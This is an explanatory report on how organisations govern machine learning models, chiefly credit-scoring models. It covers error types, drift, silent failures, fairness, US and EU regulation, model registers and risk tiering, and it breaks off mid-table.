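# Governing machine learning models in organisations: registration, versioning, monitoring, retirement, fairness review and explanation

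## How a machine learning model in use differs from other software

A machine learning model is a procedure that people fit to data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that programmers wrote. The model takes facts about a case and turns them into a score, a class, a prediction or a piece of text. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals and public agencies to decide who gets care or benefits. Governing a model means knowing that it exists, who answers for it, what staff may use it for, whether it still works, and when to change it or switch it off. Most organisations already govern their software in roughly this way, and much of that practice carries over to models, but it leaves gaps that often harm the people whom the decisions affect.

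Consumer lenders have scored applicants statistically for decades, and a number of banks have begun to adjust their modelling and compliance practices for machine learning, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) by FinRegLab, a US research centre. FinRegLab also says that familiarity with machine learning varies widely among lenders, their employees and their regulators.

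### One application, from form to letter

Suppose a woman applies to an online lender for a $10,000 personal loan. The lender's system gathers data about her from her application form, her file at a credit bureau (a company that keeps records of people's borrowing) and perhaps, with her consent, her bank account. Code then uses this data to compute *features*, the inputs the model takes. Examples are the share of her card limits in use and the number of months since her last missed payment. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) notes that lenders differ considerably in how many features they use.

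One of a model's features may be the output of someone else's model. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) describes VantageScore 4.0, a common US credit score that predicts whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on a payment. The score uses the accounts, balances, inquiries, repayment history, public records and collections in the person's credit file. It does not use race, income, address or age.

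The lender's own model combines all the features into a new score, which estimates the chance that the applicant will fall 90 days behind within a year. Her score is 12%. The lender has set a *threshold* of 10%, and its software refuses everyone at or above it, so it refuses her, possibly without any employee having looked at her application. The lender then sends her a letter. In the United States this is an adverse action notice, which gives the main reasons for the refusal or tells her that she may ask for them.

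The threshold is a business decision. If the lender moves it to 15%, she gets her loan, even though the fitted part of the model has not changed. A *model version* therefore means one fixed combination of trained parameters, code, data processing, settings and threshold, because a change to any of them can change who gets credit.

### Training, testing and the two kinds of error

The 12% comes from past loans. Data scientists take the records of earlier borrowers, with the features as they stood on the day of application and a label for whether each borrower repaid. In *training*, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores fit those outcomes as closely as possible. A model can fit its training records closely and still do badly on new people, so the team holds some records back as *test data* and measures accuracy on those.

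Even a good model makes two kinds of error. In an invented batch of 1,000 applicants, 100 would default if everyone got a loan. At the 10% threshold the lender refuses 200 people, 60 of whom would have defaulted. The other 140 are *false positives*, applicants the model flagged who would have repaid. Of the 800 people who get loans, 40 default, and these are *false negatives*. If the lender lowers the threshold to 6%, it refuses another 150 people, of whom 12 would have defaulted. False negatives fall to 28 and false positives rise to 278. The lender loses money on each false negative, while each false positive is an applicant denied a loan that she would have paid back.

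This lender trained its model in-house, so it holds the data, code and parameters and can inspect them. A *bought model* comes from a vendor, which sometimes supplies only the scores, and the buyer may know little about how the model works. Bakker and colleagues linked credit records for over 25 million people to census and tax data, but they did not have permission to report or reverse-engineer the scoring formula.

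A *hosted language model* differs even more from other software. It generates text and runs on the supplier's machines, and the customer uses it over the internet. The lender might use one to summarise bank statements or draft letters. The same request can produce different answers on different runs, and an update by the supplier can silently change behaviour across a whole application, as Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) of the software consultancy Thoughtworks warn in *AI Assurance*. Ordinary controls are inadequate even for the in-house credit model, which is the easiest of these to govern.

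### What ordinary IT governance covers

An IT department keeps a list of its systems and their owners. It limits who can log in to the systems and alter them, tests each release before it goes live, requires approval for changes, and records and repairs faults. The credit model needs all of these controls, because an intruder could do damage by editing the threshold, as could a programmer by releasing untested feature code.

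The usual controls on software first become less suitable for machine learning models at release testing. A tester of conventional software writes down the right output for a given input and checks that the program produces it. Badagi and colleagues argue that this method fails for AI systems because their output varies from run to run. Language models do vary in this way, but a typical credit model gives the same applicant the same score every time. It is hard to test because nobody can write down the right score for her. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, makes the more general point that correct behaviour in machine learning is often statistical. A predicted default risk of 12% is sound if about 12 of every 100 borrowers with her features default. A lender that refused 100 such applicants because of that score would still turn away about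 88 who would have repaid, without any test having failed.

### Behaviour that comes from data

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, observed that the learning code is a small part of a working system, and that the data flowing into the system shapes its behaviour as much as the code does. Programmers have tools that trace which pieces of code depend on which others, but comparable tools for data were far less common at the time. The paper used the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything" because dropping one feature and retraining the model may shift the weight on every other feature.

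Even improving an input can do harm, because the model has adapted to the input's old faults. Credit scores are a plausible example. Bakker and colleagues mention that the VantageScore 4.0 formula no longer counts medical bills. A lender whose model was trained on the older scores would now receive different numbers for the same people, but the model would still treat them like the old ones. Other systems can also depend on the model. Sculley and colleagues used the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output unannounced. If the lender's marketing team has started to choose its mailing list by credit score, a new version of the model changes the mailing list too, and the IT asset list may not record the link.

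A machine learning model can fail because of a change made far from the model itself, as happened at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. Cloudflare runs a model that scores each web request for signs that a bot sent it, and a database query rebuilds the model's file of features every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reported that engineers changed the access permissions on the database on 18 November 2025. Nobody had retrained or edited the model, but the query began to return duplicate rows, and the file outgrew a limit in the software that reads it. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and people saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. The engineers at first suspected an attack, and they took about three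 hours to get most traffic flowing again.

The lender's equivalent might be a credit bureau feed that starts delivering blanks, which the feature code turns into zeros. An applicant with a string of missed payments then appears to have none. The model keeps producing scores that look normal.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that serve language models, distinguishes loud failures, which trigger errors and alerts, from silent ones, which pass every standard health check while the output is wrong. Nobody can say with much confidence how common silent failures are. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people found them only through audits, complaints or manual review, weeks or months later. This is weak evidence of the overall rate because the sample is small and selected, and it includes the British Post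 Office's Horizon, an accounting system with no machine learning in it. *FailureAtlas* also argues that public records under-represent silent failures, since most organisations have no means of noticing them.

Accuracy can also fall when the code and data feeds work correctly, because the world has changed since the model was trained. This is called *drift*. Zhou distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. An advertising campaign that brings the lender younger applicants causes data drift. A sharp rise in rents causes concept drift if it makes a given level of debt harder to repay than it was when the model was trained.

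Making a model respond to such changes carries its own risk. Upstart, a US lending marketplace, uses a model that adjusts to economic conditions. In the third quarter of 2025 its conversion rate, which reflects the number of loans approved, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, although applications had reached their highest level in over three years. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) quotes the chief executive, Dave Girouard, as saying the model was "overreacting". The chief technology officer, Paul Gu, attributed the episode partly to real volatility and partly to the model's design and sampling variance. Neither man described a software fault, so an ordinary incident log would have had nothing to record. It is harder to tell whether the model had become less accurate, because there is no repayment record for loans that were never made.

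### Uneven errors and unreadable reasons

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. Among Americans aged 35 to 42 with the same credit score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black individuals fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the following four years, against 47% of White and 39% of Asian individuals. On its own, this suggests that the score is too generous to Black borrowers. However, the 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States*, by the same economists, reports that among people who had no such delinquency in the next four years, Black individuals' scores had averaged 71 points below White individuals' scores. A lender that applied one threshold to that score would therefore tend to refuse a larger share of reliable Black borrowers than of reliable White borrowers.

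Both findings hold, and better engineering will not remove the conflict between them, because when groups default at different rates, no score can be even-handed in both senses unless it predicts perfectly. These figures describe a general credit score across the population, and a particular lender's model could do better or worse. The lender has to measure its own model, since testing only whether the software runs as specified will not show how even-handed it is.

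The code of a machine learning model also does not show the reasons for its decisions. Anyone can read the reason for a refusal from a hand-written rule such as "refuse if income is below $20,000". But many credit models add up the results of many small decision trees, and their behaviour depends on thousands of parameters that no programmer chose. To compare credit models of this type in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) fitted simple linear models that imitated them and compared those. A lender that must give applicants reasons similarly needs a further method to produce them, and that method can be wrong even when the score is right.

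### Outcomes that arrive late or never

With most software, people soon notice a wrong result because a payment fails or a customer complains. A bad credit score takes months to detect because the lender has to see whether the borrower repays. FinRegLab's underwriting study tracked repayment for 12 months, a period FinRegLab chose partly because of the pandemic. If a lender used the same period and released a faulty model version in January, it would not have full results on that version's first loans until the following January.

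The problem is general. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops for NIST, the US standards institute. One barrier they list is that true outcomes are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They focused mainly on generative AI, but they consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In the invented batch of 1,000, it will eventually see the 40 defaults among the people it approved, but it will never find out that 140 of the people it refused would have repaid. It also can't safely test a new model on its old loans alone, because those loans went only to applicants an earlier model had scored as low-risk.

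Kozodoi and colleagues measured how misleading it can be to test a credit model only on past accepted applicants. In a simulation, this kind of test gave an estimated bad rate of 1.4% among the people the model would approve, but the actual rate, measured on a sample that represented all applicants, was about 21%. The simulated population was very risky, and the error was smaller on real data. The real data included a rare set of loans that a lender had granted at random, so it had repayment records for people the model would have turned down. Testing on accepted applicants alone typically misjudged the bad rate, which was around 24%, by 3.6 percentage points, which is still enough to upset a lender's pricing. A method that also used the refused applicants cut the error to 1.3 points.

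The missing outcomes also affect the next model. The lender retrains on the loans it made, so each version affects which data its successor is trained on, a loop that Sculley and colleagues described in 2015. If the first version refused a group too often, the second version will have few records of that group to learn from.

### The stages of a model's life

An organisation has to govern a model for as long as anyone relies on it. At the lender, someone proposes the credit model and enters it in the *model register*, which lists each of the organisation's models with its owner, purpose, version, risk tier and status. Data scientists build and test the model. People who can be objective then carry out *validation*, a critical check that the model is sound and fit for its stated use, which is more thorough when more depends on the result. Once a manager approves a version and it goes into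 service, staff monitor its inputs, its scores and, as they become known, the outcomes. A change to the data, the code or the threshold creates a new version, which needs its own testing and approval. Reviews of fairness and of the reasons given to applicants begin before launch and continue during use. Eventually the owner announces that the model will be withdrawn (*deprecation*) and then withdraws it (*retirement*), but keeps the records that a past applicant, a court or a regulator may still ask for. With a hosted model, the supplier sets much of this timetable.

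## The laws, guidance and standards that set the requirements

How much of this work an organisation must do depends on its type, where it operates and what its model decides. A lender that scores people in the EU faces a binding law with heavy fines, although the main duties do not begin until December 2027. US banks had detailed guidance on models from 2011 until April 2026, when their supervisory agencies replaced it with a looser text and promised not to criticise banks for departing from it. Many other organisations have only voluntary standards to follow, alongside general laws on matters such as discrimination.

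### US bank guidance, 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. It is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance set out how a bank should build, check and approve its models, and asked banks to keep a list of them and review each one at least once a year. Organisations in other sectors borrowed this approach when they began to govern their own models.

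On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued this as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13. In the bulletin, the OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

The new definition of a model is narrower than the 2011 one, which covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies now count only "complex" methods, and they exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A credit model with thousands of fitted parameters still clearly qualifies, but the hand-written rule "refuse if income is below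 $20,000" does not, although it could turn away just as many people.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The great majority of US banks are smaller, but they may still find it relevant if they rely on many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had begun to relax its position in 2025, when it told community banks that its guidance did not require annual model validation.

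The agencies want banks that remain in scope to match their effort to a model's *materiality*, which they judge by the size of what the model affects and by its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than identify it and watch for signs that it has become material. According to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the agencies deleted the yearly review, the term "Model Owner" and the explicit expectations of boards of directors from the 2011 text. Management Solutions, another consultancy, points out that the quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is rather than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Reviewers still need enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get a model changed.

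The guidance also gives applicants only limited protection because it focuses on risks to the bank. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models, and their examples are losses to the bank, errors in its accounts and bad management decisions. A model that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower costs the bank some interest, but the guidance does not treat the harm to the borrower as a risk in its own right. Applicants' protection comes mainly from other laws, including those on credit discrimination and on the reasons a lender must give for refusing credit.

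### What force the 2026 guidance has

Neither the 2011 guidance nor the current version is law, but they differ in what an examiner, the official who inspects a bank, can do with them. The agencies now write that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this disclaimer among the main changes from 2011.

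Under a footnote to the same sentence, the agencies may still act against a bank that breaks the law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that come from managing model risk badly. An examiner therefore should not fault a bank merely because its model register contains less than the guidance describes. If the bank lost track of a credit model, kept lending on its faulty scores and built up dangerous losses, the agencies could act. They would be punishing the unsafe lending, and could use the guidance at most to describe what the bank might have done instead. This makes it harder for an examiner to act early, when the register is poor but nothing has yet gone wrong.

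A second footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a message or moving money. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its ordinary risk management. Other machine learning models stay in scope. If the lender in the running example were a large bank, the April guidance would cover its credit model but not the hosted language model that drafts its letters.

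The OCC also announced in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information (a formal call for public comment) on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". The executive summary of the OCC's November framework cites the April guidance but no such request, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued one.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

Bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, gave the agency's own examiners a framework for these questions.

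"Super Intelligence", or SI, in the framework's title means what had been called artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. An executive order that autumn adopted the term for the federal government, and the OCC follows it. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers but, according to a footnote, applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest. A bank whose software agent collected an applicant's documents, ran the credit model and sent out the decision would probably have to consider both the framework and the guidance.

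The OCC wants a bank's controls to depend on what could go wrong and how much the system does on its own, not on how advanced the technology is. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This view is wider than the one the agencies took in April, when they excluded fixed rules from the definition of a model.

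The framework has sixteen components, which the lender's letter-drafting system can help illustrate. The first is *defined purpose and permitted use*. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a bank may record what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it can reach and when a person must review its work. The lender might record that the system can read the credit decision and the reasons for it but cannot alter either. In *risk classification and criticality assessment*, the bank considers how serious a wrong output would be and whether anyone could reverse it. For the lender, giving an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal would be more serious than writing a clumsy sentence.

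Much of the framework concerns control. Under *human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls*, an employee either approves each letter before it goes out or monitors the system and can intervene. *Model risk management extensions* adapt the April principles to systems whose answers vary from run to run or whose supplier keeps updating them. *Data governance* covers the data the system receives and the prompts and outputs it creates, and *privacy* includes how long the bank keeps personal data and what the vendor does with it. Under *compliance*, the bank's legal duties stay the same whether a person or a system writes the letter. *Cybersecurity* includes an agent's permissions and tools, because an attacker who took over the agent could use them.

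*Governance and accountability*, *performance monitoring* and *reporting and transparency* cover who is responsible for the system and what managers learn about it. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may track average performance and also look for rare events that could do serious harm. *Operational resilience* is the ability to notice a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it, perhaps by going back to standard letters. *Testing*, *documentation and auditability*, *third-party and vendor risk* and *internal audit and independent challenge* provide evidence that these controls work.

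The OCC's framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework and plans to update it regularly. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. The framework may still change what banks do, because it gives them good reason to prepare for questions their examiners may ask. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, observed that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind.

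### The state supervisors' guide

Online lenders are often nonbank firms. In the United States, they may hold state licences, and state agencies then examine them. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella body for these agencies, released an "AI Supervisory Framework" to help state examiners assess AI at both state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms (CSBS, 2026).

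State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), which describes their guide as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Like the OCC's framework, the guide is a resource for examiners and not a rule. It covers generative AI, and the federal agencies had published nothing comparable when PYMNTS reported on it in *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, state regulators had started to make AI part of routine supervision, which gave banks a clearer idea of how to document their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). For a licensed lender with no bank charter, the state guide probably matters more in practice than SR 26-2.

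### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across all sectors and covers firms outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Software that only carries out rules written entirely by people falls outside that definition, much as it falls outside the US definition of a model.

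The heaviest duties attach to *high-risk* systems. Some systems count as high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as lifts, that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. Most of the systems that decide about people count because of their use, which the Act lists in its Annex III. The list includes:

- assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
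- recruiting workers, promoting or dismissing them, and monitoring their performance
- deciding who gets into a school or course, and assessing what students have learned
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance
- deciding whether people qualify for public benefits and services, including health care

A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. But this exception never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. A credit model profiles people, so a lender cannot use the exception for it.

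The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Before launch, the provider must manage the system's risks, check that the training data is suitable, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. The provider must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure enough, and then register it in an EU database. For a credit model, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. After launch, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents to the authorities.

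The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant. If it finds a serious problem, it must tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A lender that scores individuals must assess the effects on their fundamental rights before it first uses the system. The Act also gives affected people a right to an explanation.

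A lender that trains its own credit model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. If it buys the model, the vendor is normally the provider, but the lender becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. Banks can meet parts of the quality management and monitoring duties by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

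These duties have not started yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. A credit model that a private lender already has in use on 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Lenders retrain their models often, so whether the rules cover an existing model may depend largely on which changes count as significant. Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

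### Other guidance and voluntary standards

The UK and Canada have their own guidance for banks. Any organisation can use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

| Instrument | Who it is for | Force | Date | AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS1/23, from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority | UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements | Supervisory expectation | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Broad definition of a model, with no exclusion for generative AI |
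| Guideline E-23, from Canada's financial supervisor OSFI | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Supervisory expectation | Final text September 2025; takes effect 1 May 2027 | Names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Voluntary; an outside auditor can certify compliance | Published December 2023 | All AI systems |
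| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Voluntary; no certificate | Version 1.0 published January 2023 | All AI systems; a supplement on generative AI followed in July 2024 |

The UK statement resembles the 2011 US guidance more than its 2026 replacement. Under the UK statement, a model's output can be qualitative, so a system that sorts applicants into categories may count as a model. Firms should also consider applying some of the same controls to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on their decisions, whereas the US agencies now exclude fixed rules. The UK regulator wants a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk, while the US agencies have removed their explicit expectations of boards. A bank that operates in both countries may find it simplest to follow the UK approach in both.

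ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has such a system and follows it. It does not show that a particular credit model is accurate or fair, or by itself prove compliance with the EU AI Act.

NIST organises its framework around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is general enough for a hospital or a retailer, so a lender has to work out the details. In February 2026 the US Treasury issued a version for finance, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It was one of the first two of six planned AI resources, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026).

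The Treasury's version is far more specific than the federal bank guidance of the same year. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the Treasury's version has 230 control objectives, developed with help from more than 100 financial institutions. Many identify who should own a control and what evidence an auditor should be able to see. The firm expects state regulators to look to guidance like this for emerging good practice. An examiner could therefore raise these objectives with a lender even though no federal agency requires them.

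### How much to leave to firms

The agencies argue that guidance should be flexible because models and banks differ too much for one set of practices. A similar model can carry different risks at two banks, and a yearly review of a trivial model takes staff away from an important one. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has applied similar reasoning to AI. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports on a July speech in which she favoured lighter regulation for low-risk uses.

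The pace of change is another reason. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, explained that regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI are changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. He added that banks must still face the risks. A detailed rule written for the systems of 2024 might well require the wrong tests today. Supervisors may also need less new guidance than it seems. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had tools to check that these systems operate safely.

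Critics reply that guidance this loose leaves the hard decisions to firms. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to settle many questions about AI, especially agents, on their own. It cited a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. This is weak support because the percentage doesn't show how many suits there were, and very few people were using generative AI in 2021.

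Some officials want firmer rules. In September a group of attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted their demands with the federal agencies' decision to exclude agentic AI from their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. That complaint was about supervision in general, made urgent by AI-enabled threats, but it also applies to the April guidance, because examiners who cannot criticise a bank for weak controls may be unable to act until damage occurs.

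Results cannot yet settle the argument. Lenders will not have a full year of repayment records for the first loans made under the April guidance until April 2027. Banks may also keep their old habits for some time because they have already built registers and validation teams. They came to pay close attention to non-binding guidance over years when examiners could criticise them for ignoring it, and that attention may fade now that the agencies have ruled out such criticism.

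Flexibility seems easiest to justify where a bank bears the cost of its own mistakes. A lender that approves too many people who default will see the losses in its accounts and has reason to fix the model without an examiner's prompting. It has much less reason to look for the reliable borrowers it turned away, who never appear in its repayment records. A bank that decides for itself which models are material, based on portfolio size and business purpose, could reasonably give such errors a low priority. The EU AI Act focuses instead on the effect on the person, so a small lender's credit model is high-risk however few loans it makes.

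## The model register, risk tiers and validation

A lender has to know that a model exists before it can decide how closely to check it. Data scientists build some models and announce them. Others come inside purchased software, such as a fraud score in a payments package, or come into use when an employee opens an account with a hosted-model supplier and pastes in an applicant's bank statement.

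Most searches for models begin with a questionnaire to department heads, who report only the things they think of as models. The person who keeps the register can find more by checking vendor contracts and invoices, code repositories, scheduled jobs, and network traffic to the suppliers of hosted models. Listing every program that reads the credit score from the lender's database would reveal the marketing team's unannounced use of it. The results of a search go out of date quickly, so the lender also needs a way to keep unregistered models out of use. Its IT department can refuse to connect a model to live data, and its purchasing department can refuse to pay a vendor, until the model has a register number.

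The lender also has to decide what to list in the register. The US bank agencies exclude fixed rules from their definition of a model, but a lender would do well to list the rule "refuse if income is below $20,000" because it turns people away. It should also record each use of a model separately, because a score that is suitable for approving loans may be unsuitable for choosing whom to mail.

Totals depend heavily on what organisations choose to count. NASA listed 18 uses of AI for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A spokeswoman attributed the rise to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, rather than any major change in use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

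### What a register entry contains

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies say that keeping a register is common industry practice. They say an effective register holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together, but they do not list any fields. In their 2011 guidance, they had asked banks to record each model's purpose, restrictions on its use, its inputs and their sources, any other models inside it, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expected the model to stay valid.

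Suppose the lender in the running example is a bank that receives 50,000 loan applications a year. Its register entry for the credit model might look like this invented example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | CR-014, version 3.2 |
| Status | In use since 3 March 2026 |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Builder | In-house credit data science team |
| Purpose | Estimate the chance that a personal-loan applicant falls 90 days behind within a year |
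| Part in the decision | Software refuses applicants who score 10% or more |
| Uses ruled out | Business loans, interest rates, marketing |
| People affected | About 50,000 applicants a year |
| Inputs | Application form, credit bureau file, bank account data where the applicant consents |
| Other models inside it | VantageScore 4.0, a bought score |
| Systems that use its output | Loan decision software, letter-drafting system |
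| Risk tier and reason | Tier 1: decides who gets credit |
| Last validation | 20 February 2026, approved with a condition |
| Condition | An employee reviews each refusal of an applicant with less than two years of credit history |
| Next review | February 2027, or earlier if an input changes |
| Fallback | Version 2.4, or decisions by loan officers |
| Evidence | Links to the code, training data, test results and validation report |

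The owner should be someone with the authority to switch the model off, which rules out most data scientists. The fields for inputs and connected systems matter most when something goes wrong elsewhere. If the credit bureau announces a change to its files, the bank can search the register for every model that uses them. The agencies count this shared dependence as aggregate risk, because one bad data feed can disrupt several models at once.

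### Gaps in public registers

Banks keep their registers private, so outsiders cannot count what is missing, but governments publish some of theirs. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects lists of AI uses from US federal agencies, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to update their lists every year. The combined list for 2025 has 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

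Even the growth since 2024 is uncertain. Government Executive put it at 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a Brookings analysis, put it at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Some agencies do not give their uses permanent identifiers, so the analysts had to match entries across the two years by agency and name, and could match only a little over 1,000.

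The most important entries are often incomplete. Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", which obliges them to report on matters such as testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. Staff may have done the work even where a field is empty. Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that staff at the IRS, the US tax service, told an inspector general they had checked the data behind their AI uses, but four of the five cases reviewed had no testing documents. Elsewhere, the work was unfinished. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported ahead of an April 2026 deadline that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

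A missing entry is harder to detect than an incomplete one. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published no inventory for 2021 to 2024. Its first inventory appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September the SBA's inspector general found the list omitted a pilot system for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. In January the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot, so a search of its contracts might have caught the omission.

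The UK has also been slow to build a complete register. Central government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with people. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, about a year after the duty began, although departments have published more since.

A complete entry can also contain little useful information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory. But the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). A bank that wants its register to help with decisions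 should therefore link each entry to test results, as the invented entry above does.

### Sorting models into tiers

Few organisations can check every model thoroughly, so they sort their models into tiers. The US bank agencies supply concepts for this but no formula. A model's exposure and purpose together determine its materiality. *Exposure* is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. The bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. *Purpose* is what the model is for, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

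*Inherent risk* comes from a model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. The bank considers inherent risk alongside materiality, so a simple model that decides $400 million of lending needs much more attention than a complicated one that affects almost nothing.

The agencies write that a bank may deem a model highly material because of "either" its exposure or its purpose. A bank could therefore rate both and use the higher rating, since an average would let a low rating on one hide a high rating on the other. It could then use inherent risk to decide how thorough the checks should be. Here is how three models at the bank might be rated, again with invented figures.

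| | Credit approval | Marketing ranking | Internal document search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decides who gets a personal loan | Picks existing customers to receive a savings offer | Finds policies and manuals for staff |
| Exposure | $400 million of new loans a year | $300,000 mailing budget | Some staff time |
| Purpose | Manages the bank's credit risk | Sells a product | Saves effort |
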